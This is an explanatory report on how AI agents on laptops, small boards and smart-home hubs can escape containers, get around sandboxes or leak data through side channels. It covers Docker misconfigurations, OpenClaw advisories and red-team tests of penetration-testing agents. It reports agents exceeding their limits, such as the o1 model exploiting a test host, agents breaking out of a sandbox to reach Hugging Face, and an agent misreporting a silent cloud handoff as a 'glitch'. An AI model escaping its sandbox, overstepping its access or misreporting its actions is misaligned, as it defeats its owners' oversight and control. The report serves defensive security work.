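# Container Escape, Sandbox Bypass and Side-Channel Attacks on AI Agents Running on Weakly Secured Devices

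## What an agent runs on, and what separates it from the device

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or calling an online service, and ordinary software carries them out. People install agents on laptops, single-board computers, smart-home hubs and cheap rented servers, and give them files, passwords and accounts. The device's safety then depends on whatever limits the agent's actions, and those limits can fail in three ways. In a container escape, code breaks out of the container that holds it. In a sandbox bypass, the container or other sandbox holds, but a trusted program outside it produces the forbidden effect. In a side-channel leak, the device reveals secrets through the timing, traffic, power draw or radio emissions of a computation.

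Container escape, sandbox bypass and side-channel attacks are all older than language models. Agents change the attacker's starting point because an outsider who can get text to the model may already be able to run commands.

### From a request to the disk

When a user types "tidy my downloads folder" into an agent on a laptop, the sentence goes first to the agent runtime, the software around the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited the source code of such software and named its main parts. The request passes through most of them. The prompt builder combines the sentence with standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools. It sends the result to the model, which may run on the laptop or on a provider's servers.

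The model can only reply with text. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, such as one to list the files in a folder, and the surrounding application does the work. The runtime's parser extracts the tool's name and arguments from the reply, a permission gate decides whether the action may go ahead, and if it may, the tool dispatcher starts the code that performs it.

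That code runs as a process, which is a running program together with its own memory, open files and network ports. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files, devices and processes, has direct access to the disk. To read the folder, the process therefore makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes this as the basic interface between applications and the kernel. The kernel checks that the process's user account may read the folder, fetches the data through the disk's driver and returns a list of names.

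The runtime adds that list to the conversation, and the model requests a new folder for invoices, then the transfer of eleven files into it. Each move goes through the parser, gate, dispatcher and kernel again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a request. A memory writer may save a note for next time.

The kernel checked only the account. It cannot distinguish a move that the user wanted from one that came from a stranger's text. Strangers' text is already in the prompt, because a downloads folder is full of files that other people named and wrote.

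### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

In systems security, a sandbox is any mechanism that limits what an untrusted program can read, change or contact. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use the word in a different sense, to mean simulators and supervised trials.

*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) compares the main ways to separate an agent from a Linux machine. The simplest is a separate user account, where file permissions limit what the agent can read and change. A container goes further by giving a group of processes a restricted view of the system, but they still use the kernel of the host, which is the device and operating system on which everything runs. A program called the container runtime sets the container up. A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor runs it and keeps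 it separate from the host, with help from the processor. The last option is a second physical machine, which involves no guest and therefore has no path from guest to host.

An ordinary container shares its host's kernel. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five products for running AI-written code on one server and read the kernel version visible inside each. Four showed a kernel of their own, real or synthetic, while Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, showed the host's exact version string. Any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger is therefore as exposed inside that container as outside it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) likewise treats a single kernel vulnerability as sufficient for an agent to escape on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

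How strongly a sandbox isolates an agent and how much authority the agent has inside it are separate choices. Nagashima gives agents full administrator rights inside a virtual machine but keeps control of the host outside it. An attacker who takes over that virtual machine still gets every access token stored in it, and deleting the machine afterwards does not revoke them. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, uses "south boundary" for the protection of the host from the agent. Its "north boundary" keeps data inside the sandbox from leaving over the network, which even a perfect south boundary cannot do.

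### Five layers where separation can fail

Jarkas, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *A Container Security Survey*, provide the layer model that Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, used to build a test of whether AI agents can break out. With an agent in the picture, the layers look like this:

| Layer | What sits there | Example of a failure |
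|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Software that starts, places and connects containers, such as Kubernetes | A control service takes orders from inside a container |
| Application | The agent runtime and its add-ons | The runtime runs an add-on's code before checking permission |
| Container runtime | The program that sets up and starts containers | The container starts with too many rights, or the set-up code has a flaw |
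| Kernel | The core that all containers on the host share | A flaw gives an ordinary process the kernel's own powers |
| Hardware | Processor, memory, radios | A shared cache or a radio emission carries a secret |

Marchand and colleagues wrote 18 tasks: four for orchestration, eight for the container runtime and six for the kernel. They left out the application layer because its flaws depend on the particular program, and hardware because such attacks need special equipment and timing. These exclusions make sense for a standard test but suit a household device less well, since it may have no orchestration layer, its application layer is large and new, and a visitor can reach its hardware. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published advisories on source-code flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines. The count partly reflects how closely people have looked, but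 every part of such a runtime has the full rights of the user who launched it, so nothing else inside the program contains a fault in the parser or the memory writer.

A virtual machine splits the kernel layer into a guest kernel and a host kernel. An attacker who has compromised the guest kernel must still get through the hypervisor to reach the host kernel.

### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

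To attack an ordinary program, such as a photo viewer or a web server, an attacker usually needs a flaw that makes it run foreign code. An agent with a command line routinely runs new code as part of its work. As Marchand and colleagues put it, such deployments grant code execution "by design", and the open question is what that code can reach.

Text that an agent reads can also determine which code it runs. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in that text and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions, and that training or marking text only adds the distinction afterwards. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which outsiders can persuade to use its authority on their behalf.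 Model-level defences lower the success rate of these attacks, but adaptive attackers keep getting past them, according to *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026). The paper concludes that the system around the model must be able to contain an agent that an attacker already controls.

An agent is harder to contain than a fixed program. An administrator can watch a print server for a week, list what it does and block everything else. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents' code under Linux, points out that an agent's behaviour is generated, so nobody has such a list in advance. The same agent may repair a software build one day and sort invoices the next, and both jobs can involve legitimate downloads from the internet.

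Agents also do not separate their own tasks the way operating systems do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between successive tools in the agents it examined. The tools' results all go into one shared model context, so an instruction from a web page can still be there when the agent opens a file of passwords two steps later.

Zhang and colleagues describe the flaws in the runtime as ordinary software faults, of kinds programmers have long known. These faults are worse in an agent's runtime because of the authority it holds.

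### Who attacks, and from where

The attacker's identity hardly matters when designing a sandbox. *SideKernel* assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever turned the agent hostile. But the attacker's identity matters a good deal to the owner of a particular device, because different attackers can reach different layers.

An attacker who injects instructions needs the least access. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes such attackers as "untrusted-but-admitted": the sender of an email, the writer of a web page, a member of a group chat. They have no rights on the host and no direct access to it. They enter at the application layer, and the agent's commands then carry the attack to the container runtime and the kernel, or to the orchestration layer if the agent holds credentials for it. They can reach the hardware layer only through software, for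 instance with code that times accesses to a shared cache.

A malicious add-on has the same reach and faces fewer obstacles. Many agents load "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code, published by strangers. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) analyses an attack in which the harmful content stays on the device until the agent uses the skill, with no further action by the attacker. The attack needs no extra privileges because the agent's existing ones are enough. If the runtime loads the add-on's code into its own process, that code may run outside the sandbox.

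Another program on the device starts on the host, so a container around the agent does not block it. At the application layer, a program running under the same user account can often read the agent's files and connect to its local services. It can also attack the kernel with system calls. At the hardware layer, it can monitor the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Cache timing leaks information between processes and even between virtual machines, according to the overview in IEEE's *Side-channel Attacks*. If the program takes over the kernel, little stays private. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) lists credentials and the model's stored working state among the data then at risk, and an attacker might reconstruct the prompt from that state.

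An attacker near the device starts at the hardware layer. According to the IEEE overview, the electromagnetic field around a working chip carries the same data-dependent signal as its power supply. Someone within radio range can also record the pattern of encrypted traffic. Someone who can pick up the device can read the agent's files from an unencrypted storage card, and can often change the operating system as well.

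The agent itself can also be the threat when it pursues a task past its limits. Marchand and colleagues recount a 2024 case from OpenAI's documentation of its o1 model. During a hacking exercise, the model found a misconfigured control service for containers on the test host and used it to start containers and read protected files. In their own tests, agents found four routes that the designers had not intended, including default login credentials left in the surrounding virtual machine. *SideKernel* cites a larger incident, in which OpenAI's agents chained several vulnerabilities to leave their sandbox and local network and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents in the o1 exercise and in Marchand's tests had orders to attack something, so those two cases are better evidence of opportunism than of any wish to get out. Such an agent can reach the same parts of a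 device as an injected instruction can, namely the application, container runtime and kernel, plus orchestration where it exists. Filtering text from outsiders gives no protection, because no outsider is involved.

### Escape, bypass and side channel

The clearest recent example of a container escape comes from runc, a widely used container runtime. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains the flaws. A misleading file link could make runc attach the wrong file while preparing a container. This gave the container write access to files that control kernel settings, which an attacker could use to control or crash the host. The attacker could get past runc's check with the right timing, and a corrected version of runc fixes the problem.

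A sandbox bypass leaves the sandbox itself intact. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports one in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The sandbox let the agent edit files in the project folder, including the project's own copy of the program that runs Python code. An editor extension outside the sandbox later ran that copy while looking for Python installations, and so ran whatever the agent had put there. Cursor's makers have fixed this. The researchers, from Pillar Security, also tested three other coding agents and found that in almost every case the agent did not need to break the sandbox directly. They call all of these "escapes" in the series title, but most are bypasses in the sense used here.

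Which defense helps depends on this difference. A virtual machine around the container would have prevented an exploit of the runc flaw from reaching the real host, but it would not have stopped the Cursor bypass if the project folder were shared with the host and the editor still ran what it found there.

A side-channel attacker infers secrets by measuring a system as it runs, without having to break the sandbox or trick another program into helping. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as typical sources. Sandbox designers mostly leave the problem out. Commey, *Sandlock*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov, and Marchand and colleagues all place some or all side channels outside their scope, so a good result in any of these works is not evidence of protection against the side channels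 it excludes.

### What makes a device weakly secured

A weakly secured device is a host with at least one of five faults: late patches, excessive rights for the agent, missing hardware protection, open network services, or easy physical access. These faults help some of the three families of attack more than others.

| Fault | Container escape | Sandbox bypass | Side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late patches | Strongly: known kernel and runtime flaws stay open | Strongly, when the missing fix is in the agent or editor | Somewhat, when the missing fix is for the processor |
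| Excessive rights | Strongly: an over-privileged container is easy to leave | Strongly: more files and services that other programs trust | Somewhat: access to precise hardware counters |
| Missing hardware protection | Makes a successful escape worse, since all memory is readable | Little | Somewhat: no shielding against nearby measurement |
| Open network services | Strongly, if the service controls containers | Strongly: the service acts on the attacker's behalf | Somewhat: outsiders can send requests and time the replies |
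| Easy physical access | Little; the attacker no longer needs an escape | Somewhat: altered files that trusted programs load | Strongly |

Products often run with these faults unfixed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the projects behind the sandboxing engines generally had fixes ready when a flaw became public, but the products built on them took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt the fixes. Any delay by the owner in updating the product adds to that time.

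An agent can have excessive rights by default. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off on a new installation and commands run on the host without prompts, because the software is designed for one trusted operator. Its optional container is much stricter, with no network, a read-only system and an ordinary user account. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that a regular installation accepts connections only from the device itself, but the ready-made container images listen on an exposed address and need authentication. Someone who chooses a container image for safety may therefore expose the agent to the local network. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of tens of thousands of agent installations exposed online and open to remote code execution.

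Device owners sometimes cannot fix missing hardware protection. Abdollahi and colleagues designed their system around a trusted execution environment, a feature of newer Arm processors that shields an agent's memory even from the device's operating system. When they published in April 2026, no commercial chip offered this feature, so they had to use a prototype on a small development board.

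## How agents are deployed on personal computers, small boards and smart-home hubs

Most of the evidence about agents on people's own machines concerns OpenClaw. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot and renamed it twice in the last week of January 2026, first to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. By May it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

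OpenClaw runs on macOS, Linux and Windows. Its central part, the gateway, stays running on the host and connects the model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security-ratings company Bitsight, Cruz lists the machines it usually runs on: an old laptop, a Raspberry Pi, a rented cloud server, or a Mac mini, which many people bought to run OpenClaw.

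OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and its makers call the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Cruz quotes Steinberger's advice that "most non-techies should not install this" and adds that many users click through the setup program's warnings.

### Small boards

A guide from Raspberry Pi, which makes small single-board computers, recommends running OpenClaw on one of them to keep it away from the files on a main computer. This protects those files, but an agent soon needs access to something else. For example, the guide's author gave the agent the login to a second board so that it could build a wedding photo booth there. A reader objected that an agent on the home Wi-Fi could still do a lot of damage to the network that people use for banking.

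The Chinese hardware company Sipeed makes an agent for much cheaper boards, advertised in *PicoClaw* (2026) as running on a $10 board and using less than 10 megabytes of memory. Recent versions need 10 to 20 megabytes, while OpenClaw needs more than a gigabyte. PicoClaw also runs on ten-year-old Android phones, few of which still get security updates.

PicoClaw's defaults are stricter than OpenClaw's. The agent may read, change and run files only inside one workspace folder, and a list of blocked commands, such as those for wiping disks, applies even if the user lifts that limit. However, PicoClaw's own tools enforce these limits, not the kernel, so a mistake in the checks would expose everything the user's account can read. The gateway listens only for connections from the same machine. The optional web console has no authentication, and Sipeed warns users to keep it off the public internet.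 It also warns of possible unresolved network security problems and advises against production use before version 1.0.

ZeroClaw is another agent for the same boards. A reader of Raspberry Pi's guide recommended it as even smaller, but other readers replied that the link led to an unofficial copy of the code. Sipeed also warns that third parties have registered many web domains that use PicoClaw's name. Someone who installs the wrong copy gives a stranger's program the access meant for the agent, and later hardening of the genuine project won't protect them.

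### Counting exposed agents

In January 2026, several companies that scan the whole internet for responding devices began counting OpenClaw control pages. Censys searched its scans for the page's title, as did Hunt.io in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). Bitsight probed OpenClaw's usual port, a numbered entry point for network connections, across the internet every day. SecurityScorecard began with titles and then matched the page's browser icon, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Three days after SecurityScorecard's first report, Constantinescu (2026) reported a much higher figure from the company in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The latest count with a stated method is in CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

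| Scan | Date in 2026 | Count | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages titled with either of the two older names |
| Hunt.io | 3 February | About 17,500 | Pages titled with any of the three names, on any port |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Every instance seen on at least one day, usual port only |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214 | Pages with a matching icon |
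| SecurityScorecard | 12 February | Over 135,000 | A continuously updated count |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Censys's software fingerprint, on four ports |

The counts differ partly because the number of exposed instances was growing. Censys recorded a rise from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. The unit also varies between instances and internet addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses. Bitsight's total includes instances that had gone offline before the last scan.

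The choice of ports to scan may matter most. Hunt.io found only 47.3% of its instances on the usual port, and most of the rest on the standard ports for websites. Bitsight's scan and the March count both missed those. If Hunt.io's split still held in March, the full number would have been about 133,000 instead of 63,070, hardly lower than the earlier count of 135,000. CyberDesserts compares 63,070 directly with 135,000 and credits the 53% drop to patches and safer settings.

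Larger figures are less well supported. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 instances in late March. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, summarises an undated list of 605,904 instances. The list comes without a method and promotes a commercial hosting product.

Most of the exposed control pages that Censys saw still required an access token. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote takeover and put the share at 63%, but 12,812 is 45% of the addresses and 32% of the instances it counted. As an example of what an unprotected page can allow, MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January, read credentials for connected services from OpenClaw's configuration file, and gained administrator rights inside the container by typing requests into the chat.

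### The disputed default

According to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), SecurityScorecard's report of 9 February blamed the software, finding that OpenClaw listened on all of a machine's network interfaces unless the user restricted it. But Censys says that OpenClaw listens only locally by default, and Cruz found that the setup program asks the user to choose.

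Some of the disagreement is probably because OpenClaw's gateway listens beyond the local machine by default in containers. OpenClaw's *networking and storage* page confirms this default for the project's container setup script, but another OpenClaw page lists local-only listening as the default there too. Either the default changed or the documentation is inconsistent. On an ordinary installation, the gateway is reachable from other machines only if someone has opened it up.

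Cruz explains that this tends to happen when people rent a server to reach their assistant from anywhere and choose the wider setting. The browser page then does not work over an unencrypted connection, so some users switched off the check on which device was connecting. Others put a relay program in front of the gateway, which made strangers' connections look local. The software required a password or access token, but it accepted a single letter. Versions from before the final renaming to OpenClaw could run with no authentication, and Bitsight saw installations of one of them, Moltbot, still increasing after OpenClaw had replaced it.

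OpenClaw's makers have since closed some of these routes for users who install the updates. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway will not start on a non-local address without authentication and no longer treats connections through an unrecognised relay as local. Its security audit also warns about access tokens shorter than 24 characters.

### What a scan cannot see

Hunt.io concludes that most exposed agents are deliberate server installations, although news coverage suggests careless people running them on laptops and Mac minis at home. In a sample of 2,500 addresses, it found 98.6% on commercial hosting and only 20 addresses on the networks of internet service providers. CyberDesserts found about half of the March instances at Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu alone.

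This finding is weak evidence of where most agents run. A home router usually shares one public address among all the devices in the house and drops unrequested incoming connections, so a scan can't detect an agent on a laptop behind it, even if the agent is open to everyone on the Wi-Fi. Private tunnels also hide agents, and Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many people use them. The scans therefore give a rough number of agents that anyone on the internet can contact, but no estimate of the number in homes.

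A router also doesn't block harmful text, because the agent fetches messages and web pages itself. Techzine reports that, until a fix in January, a malicious link could give an attacker control of an OpenClaw agent even if the agent accepted connections only from its own machine.

### Agents that control a home

Smart-home companies are adding their own agents. SwitchBot sells a hub that it advertises as having local AI, and Home Assistant, a popular program for running a smart home, can let language models use its device controls. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a working set-up of this kind.

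In one study, OpenClaw agents ran on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer, which passed commands to Home Assistant. The agents controlled lights and switches and had access to a camera, motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. They sent each other messages through MQTT, a simple protocol that many household devices already use. A central program called the broker forwards every MQTT message.

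The broker accepted every kind of forgery the researchers tried: messages with no sender, messages with a false sender, repeats of old messages, and commands sent straight to safety-critical channels. An attacker needs network access to the broker and credentials for it, but one compromised device on the network provides both. In 150 trials with a light, a command took 117 milliseconds on average to reach the device and produce a confirmed change. A door lock takes about 500 milliseconds to turn, which is enough time for monitoring software to step in but not for a person.

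As an unplanned side effect, the forgeries led the agent on the Mac mini to treat the whole channel as untrustworthy and refuse the operator's genuine commands until a person confirmed them over Telegram. An attacker could use this effect to lock an owner out without taking over any agent.

The phone was the weak point when conditions got worse. After the researchers cut its Wi-Fi, nobody could command or monitor it for 35.7 seconds, until they could reach it again over USB. Nearly all of the delay came from the network connection rather than from MQTT. A phone that switched to mobile data would probably recover sooner.

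The researchers then sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor readings, more than its local model could hold. The runtime passed the work to Anthropic's cloud service without notifying the user. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the MQTT messages looked normal. Only the phone's lookups of Anthropic's internet address revealed the switch. An attacker who can flood a small device with data can force its agent to send private context out of the house, though the data goes to a model provider, not to the attacker.

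Zhan and colleagues also report that no data left the home network in normal operation, but this applies only to traffic between the devices, since ordinary model calls in the test bed went to cloud providers. All the figures come from one home network, and the researchers did not test any fixes.

### Attack tests on OpenClaw and its variants

Several Chinese companies sell their own versions of OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five of these products on the same 205 harmful tasks and counted how many each carried out.

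| Product | Company and usual location | All tasks (of 205) | Getting credentials (of 14) | Sending data out (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Tencent, user's computer | 113 | 12 | 12 |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI, user's computer | 102 | 8 | 2 |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI, mostly cloud | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine, cloud | 61 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenClaw | Open source, user's machine | 40 | 0 | 0 |
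| MaxClaw | MiniMax, cloud | 33 | 1 | 0 |

QClaw's total of 113 successes, or 55%, somewhat overstates the damage, because a third of them were tasks an administrator might routinely request, such as listing user accounts or network settings. The successes in the credential and data columns are more worrying.

The products did not all use the same model, so the results in the table cannot be used to rank the runtimes. QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 mini. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenClaw to Kimi K2.5, it carried out 50 tasks, including four of the credential tasks that GPT-5.4 mini had refused. KimiClaw, also on Kimi K2.5, carried out 84. Both the model and the runtime therefore affect how many tasks an agent carries out. Newer models may refuse more of these tasks, but the credentials stay in the same place when a model refuses.

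The agents protected well-known targets, such as the system's password file, better than places where secrets end up by accident, such as command history, configuration files and environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts, which often contain access tokens). In some OpenClaw tests, the agent printed a full private login key in its reply. QClaw had the worst results for credentials, even though, according to Wang and colleagues, it comes with a sandbox from Tencent's security software.

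## How containers work, and how configuration mistakes open them

A container can provide less protection than its owner expects, as QClaw's sandbox did, because it is an ordinary Linux process with several separate restrictions. The container runtime applies these restrictions when it starts the process, and one careless setting can remove any of them.

OpenClaw and many other agents start their containers through Docker. The agent runtime sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background service that normally runs as root (the Linux administrator account). The daemon then uses a container runtime such as runc to start the container.

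### What the runtime sets up

Namespaces control what the process can see by giving it private versions of things the kernel manages. An agent in its own process namespace can list and stop only the programs in its container, not the owner's browser. A network namespace gives it separate network ports, so it cannot connect to a service that listens only on the host's local address. Containers on one host can still contact each other unless someone prevents it, and Docker compares them to physical machines connected through an Ethernet switch. A hijacked agent may therefore be able to reach a smart-home program in another container. Some things have no private version, including the system date and the keyring where the kernel stores keys for programs.

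Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. On a Raspberry Pi, they can stop a runaway agent from freezing the whole board. They don't protect data, since a container within its limits can still read every file it has access to.

Capabilities divide root's powers into separate permissions, such as loading code into the kernel, changing network settings or opening a low-numbered port. Docker gives each container only a few of these by default, so an intruder who becomes root inside a container has much less power than root on the host. Docker warns that the default set may still leave gaps in the container's isolation, alone or in combination with a kernel flaw. Root inside the container also normally has the same user ID as root on the host, so it can change any file in a host folder that the container can write to.

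Seccomp is a kernel filter that limits which system calls the process can make. By default, Docker blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls and allows the rest. Many of the blocked calls, such as those for mounting disks or restarting the machine, also need a capability that the container lacks, so they would fail even without the filter. Docker added other blocks in response to past attacks. It blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers. A newer rule blocks one route to the kernel's encryption functions, following a flaw from 2026. Users get such additions only if they update Docker. The filter can't read file names, so it can't allow a call for harmless files and block the same call for sensitive ones.

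AppArmor and SELinux add mandatory access control, which is a set of rules that the administrator sets and that apply even to root. They can forbid a container from writing to the files that control kernel settings, even when ordinary file permissions would allow it. Docker supplies a set of rules for AppArmor, and Red Hat supplies one for SELinux. Docker describes such rules as an extra safety net that overlaps greatly with capabilities. A small board whose version of Linux has neither system switched on lacks this protection.

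A process in a container sees a small Linux file system, created from a template called an image, instead of the host's disk. The image doesn't include the owner's files, so people usually mount, or connect, a folder from the host for the agent to work on. Any changes the agent makes in that folder are also made on the host. A read-only mount prevents changes, but the agent can still read the files and, if it has a network connection, send them elsewhere.

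### Settings that undo the isolation

The common configuration mistakes each take away one or more of these parts.

| Setting | What it removes | What code in the container can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Limits on capabilities, the seccomp filter and AppArmor's rules | Use the host's disks and devices directly |
| Writable host folder | The private file system, for that folder | Change files that programs on the host later load |
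| Access to Docker's control socket | Every part, indirectly | Order a new container that has no restrictions |
| Host's network namespace | The separate network | Reach services intended only for the host itself |
| Host's process namespace | The separate process list | See the host's programs and, with enough rights, stop them or read their memory |
| Disabled filters | Seccomp or AppArmor | Attack parts of the kernel that were closed before |

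The control socket looks like an ordinary file, but programs on the host use it to send requests to the Docker daemon. A program can request a container with the host's entire disk mounted inside. Because the daemon has root privileges and Docker doesn't limit what the container may change on that disk, the program can then use the container to rewrite any file on the host, including those that hold passwords or list the programs to start at boot. This is why Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon.

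An owner who mounts Docker's control socket into an agent's container gives the agent root on the host, however strict the container's other settings are. An agent running outside a container has the same power if its user account is allowed to use the socket. Neither case depends on a flaw in the kernel or in Docker, so no update will fix them.

Docker used to accept requests on a local network port, which a malicious web page could reach through the user's own browser. Version 0.5.2 switched to a socket file so that file permissions would control access. Owners can still open the Docker daemon to the network, but it now won't start if they do this without encryption. A firewall that blocks other machines doesn't fully protect the daemon, because containers on the same host may still be able to connect to it.

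People mostly mount the socket because a program in a container needs to start other containers. For example, if an OpenClaw owner runs the gateway in a container and turns on sandboxing, the gateway needs the host's control socket to start the sandboxes. The gateway also handles strangers' messages, and an attacker who takes it over can then take over the host. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* tells users not to pass the socket to the sandboxes, which stops the agent's commands from reaching it, but the gateway still has full access.

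On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker Desktop runs containers in a Linux virtual machine, so root on the "host" means root in that virtual machine, plus access to any folders the owner shares with it.

### OpenClaw's first Docker sandbox

OpenClaw's original sandbox accepted four of the six settings in the table: writable host folders, the control socket, the host's network and disabled filters. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traced the cause to code that passed these settings from OpenClaw's configuration to Docker without checking them. One of the project's tests used the control socket as its example of a host path to mount.

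The developers had assumed that the configuration always came from a trusted operator. But a malicious add-on could also change it, as could an agent session with write access to OpenClaw's stored settings. The next sandbox would then start with, for example, the control socket inside it, through which the agent's code could take over the host.

According to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-W235-X559-36MG* (2026), the flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can influence the sandbox's configuration or an operator pastes in settings from an untrusted source. A stranger's message was therefore not enough unless it could get the agent to edit the configuration. Pasting is a realistic risk for OpenClaw's users, since many are not technical and may well copy settings from guides. The US government's database of software flaws lists the severity as 7.7 out of 10 (NVD, *CVE-2026-27002 Detail*).

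Version 2026.2.15 fixed the flaw mainly by adding a validation module that checks the settings before OpenClaw requests a container from Docker. The module blocks mounts of the control socket, sensitive system folders, and any parent folder that contains them. The new version also rejects settings that put the container on the host's network or disable its filters.

NVD lists "none" as OpenClaw's default for the old sandbox's network, while Docker normally connects a new container to a network, so OpenClaw's developers had chosen at least one stricter setting. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they conclude that the sandbox's isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults. But the developers had not added a check for configurations that overrode the safe choice. A default only helps until it is changed, and on a machine with an agent, an add-on or the agent itself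 could change it.

The first set of checks also left gaps. NVD's *CVE-2026-32038 Detail* reports that before version 2026.2.24, a sandbox could not join the host's network but could still join another container's, though only a trusted operator could choose that setting. OSV's *CVE-2026-27523* (2026) describes a second gap, which the same version closed. If part of a folder's path was a link and the last part did not exist yet, the path could pass the check and later lead to a forbidden location.

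The original list of forbidden folders also omitted the places in an ordinary user's home folder where programs keep login keys and cloud credentials, though it included system settings and root's home folder. OpenClaw now blocks many of those places too. A list of forbidden folders can only include what its writers thought of, so a short list of permitted folders is safer where the agent's work allows it.

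According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, today's optional sandbox cuts off the network, makes the system read-only, removes all capabilities by default, and stops processes inside from gaining new privileges. The gateway still runs outside the sandbox, as does any tool the owner has allowed to run with elevated rights.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that 39 of the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw by mid-April 2026 were about the container boundary. Two of these were critical and 14 were of high severity. One of the 39 concerned the remote screen for the sandbox's browser, which had no password, so anyone who could reach it over the network could control the sandbox. OpenClaw has since added a password.

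### Agents that test other people's security

Penetration-testing agents look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. They are hard to isolate in containers because they download and run files from machines that may be hostile. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents of this kind from the point of view of an attacker who controls the target. The researchers work for Cracken, a security company with its own product in this market, but they describe the attack routes they found in enough detail for others to check.

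The researchers first needed to run code where the agent worked. They placed a program on the target that looked useful but had a hidden flaw, which a prepared data file would trigger. The agents inspected the program, found nothing malicious and ran it in 176 of 180 attempts. In the other four, the model refused the whole job at the start. These attempts used rebuilt versions of ten of the agents with six current models, so the rate may differ in the real products. It is still high enough that a container for such an agent should be able to contain hostile code.

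Three of the 12 agents (METATRON, nebula and xalgorix) had no operating-system sandbox, so the attacker's code ran directly on the host. The other nine used Docker, though for three of them the container was optional and the researchers switched it on. The researchers reached the host in some way from seven of the nine containers. Adding the three unsandboxed agents gives the paper's total of ten out of 12.

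The paper describes six of the seven routes to the host in detail.

| Agent | What cancelled the isolation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | Privileged mode and the host's network | Full control of the host |
| DarkMoon | Control socket in the container where the agent runs commands | Full control of the host |
| PentAGI | Control socket, included by the standard installation guide | Full control of the host |
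| PentestAgent | Writable host folder with settings that name programs to start | Code runs on the host under the user's account |
| AIRecon | Host's network, plus an agent runtime on the host that took orders without a password | Code runs on the host |
| RedAmon | A service without a password that could start containers | Access to the host's network only |

The paper's summary table marks the seventh, PentestGPT, as a full takeover, which would bring the number of full takeovers to nine among the 12 agents. However, the text gives the total as eight, and the list of escape routes omits PentestGPT. Five of the nine containers are therefore clear cases of an attacker running code on the host.

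None of the six routes in the table relied on a kernel flaw. With PentestAgent and AIRecon, the attacker did not have to break out of the container, because a program on the host did the damage after reading a changed file or accepting a request. Both are sandbox bypasses, and a better container runtime would not have stopped them.

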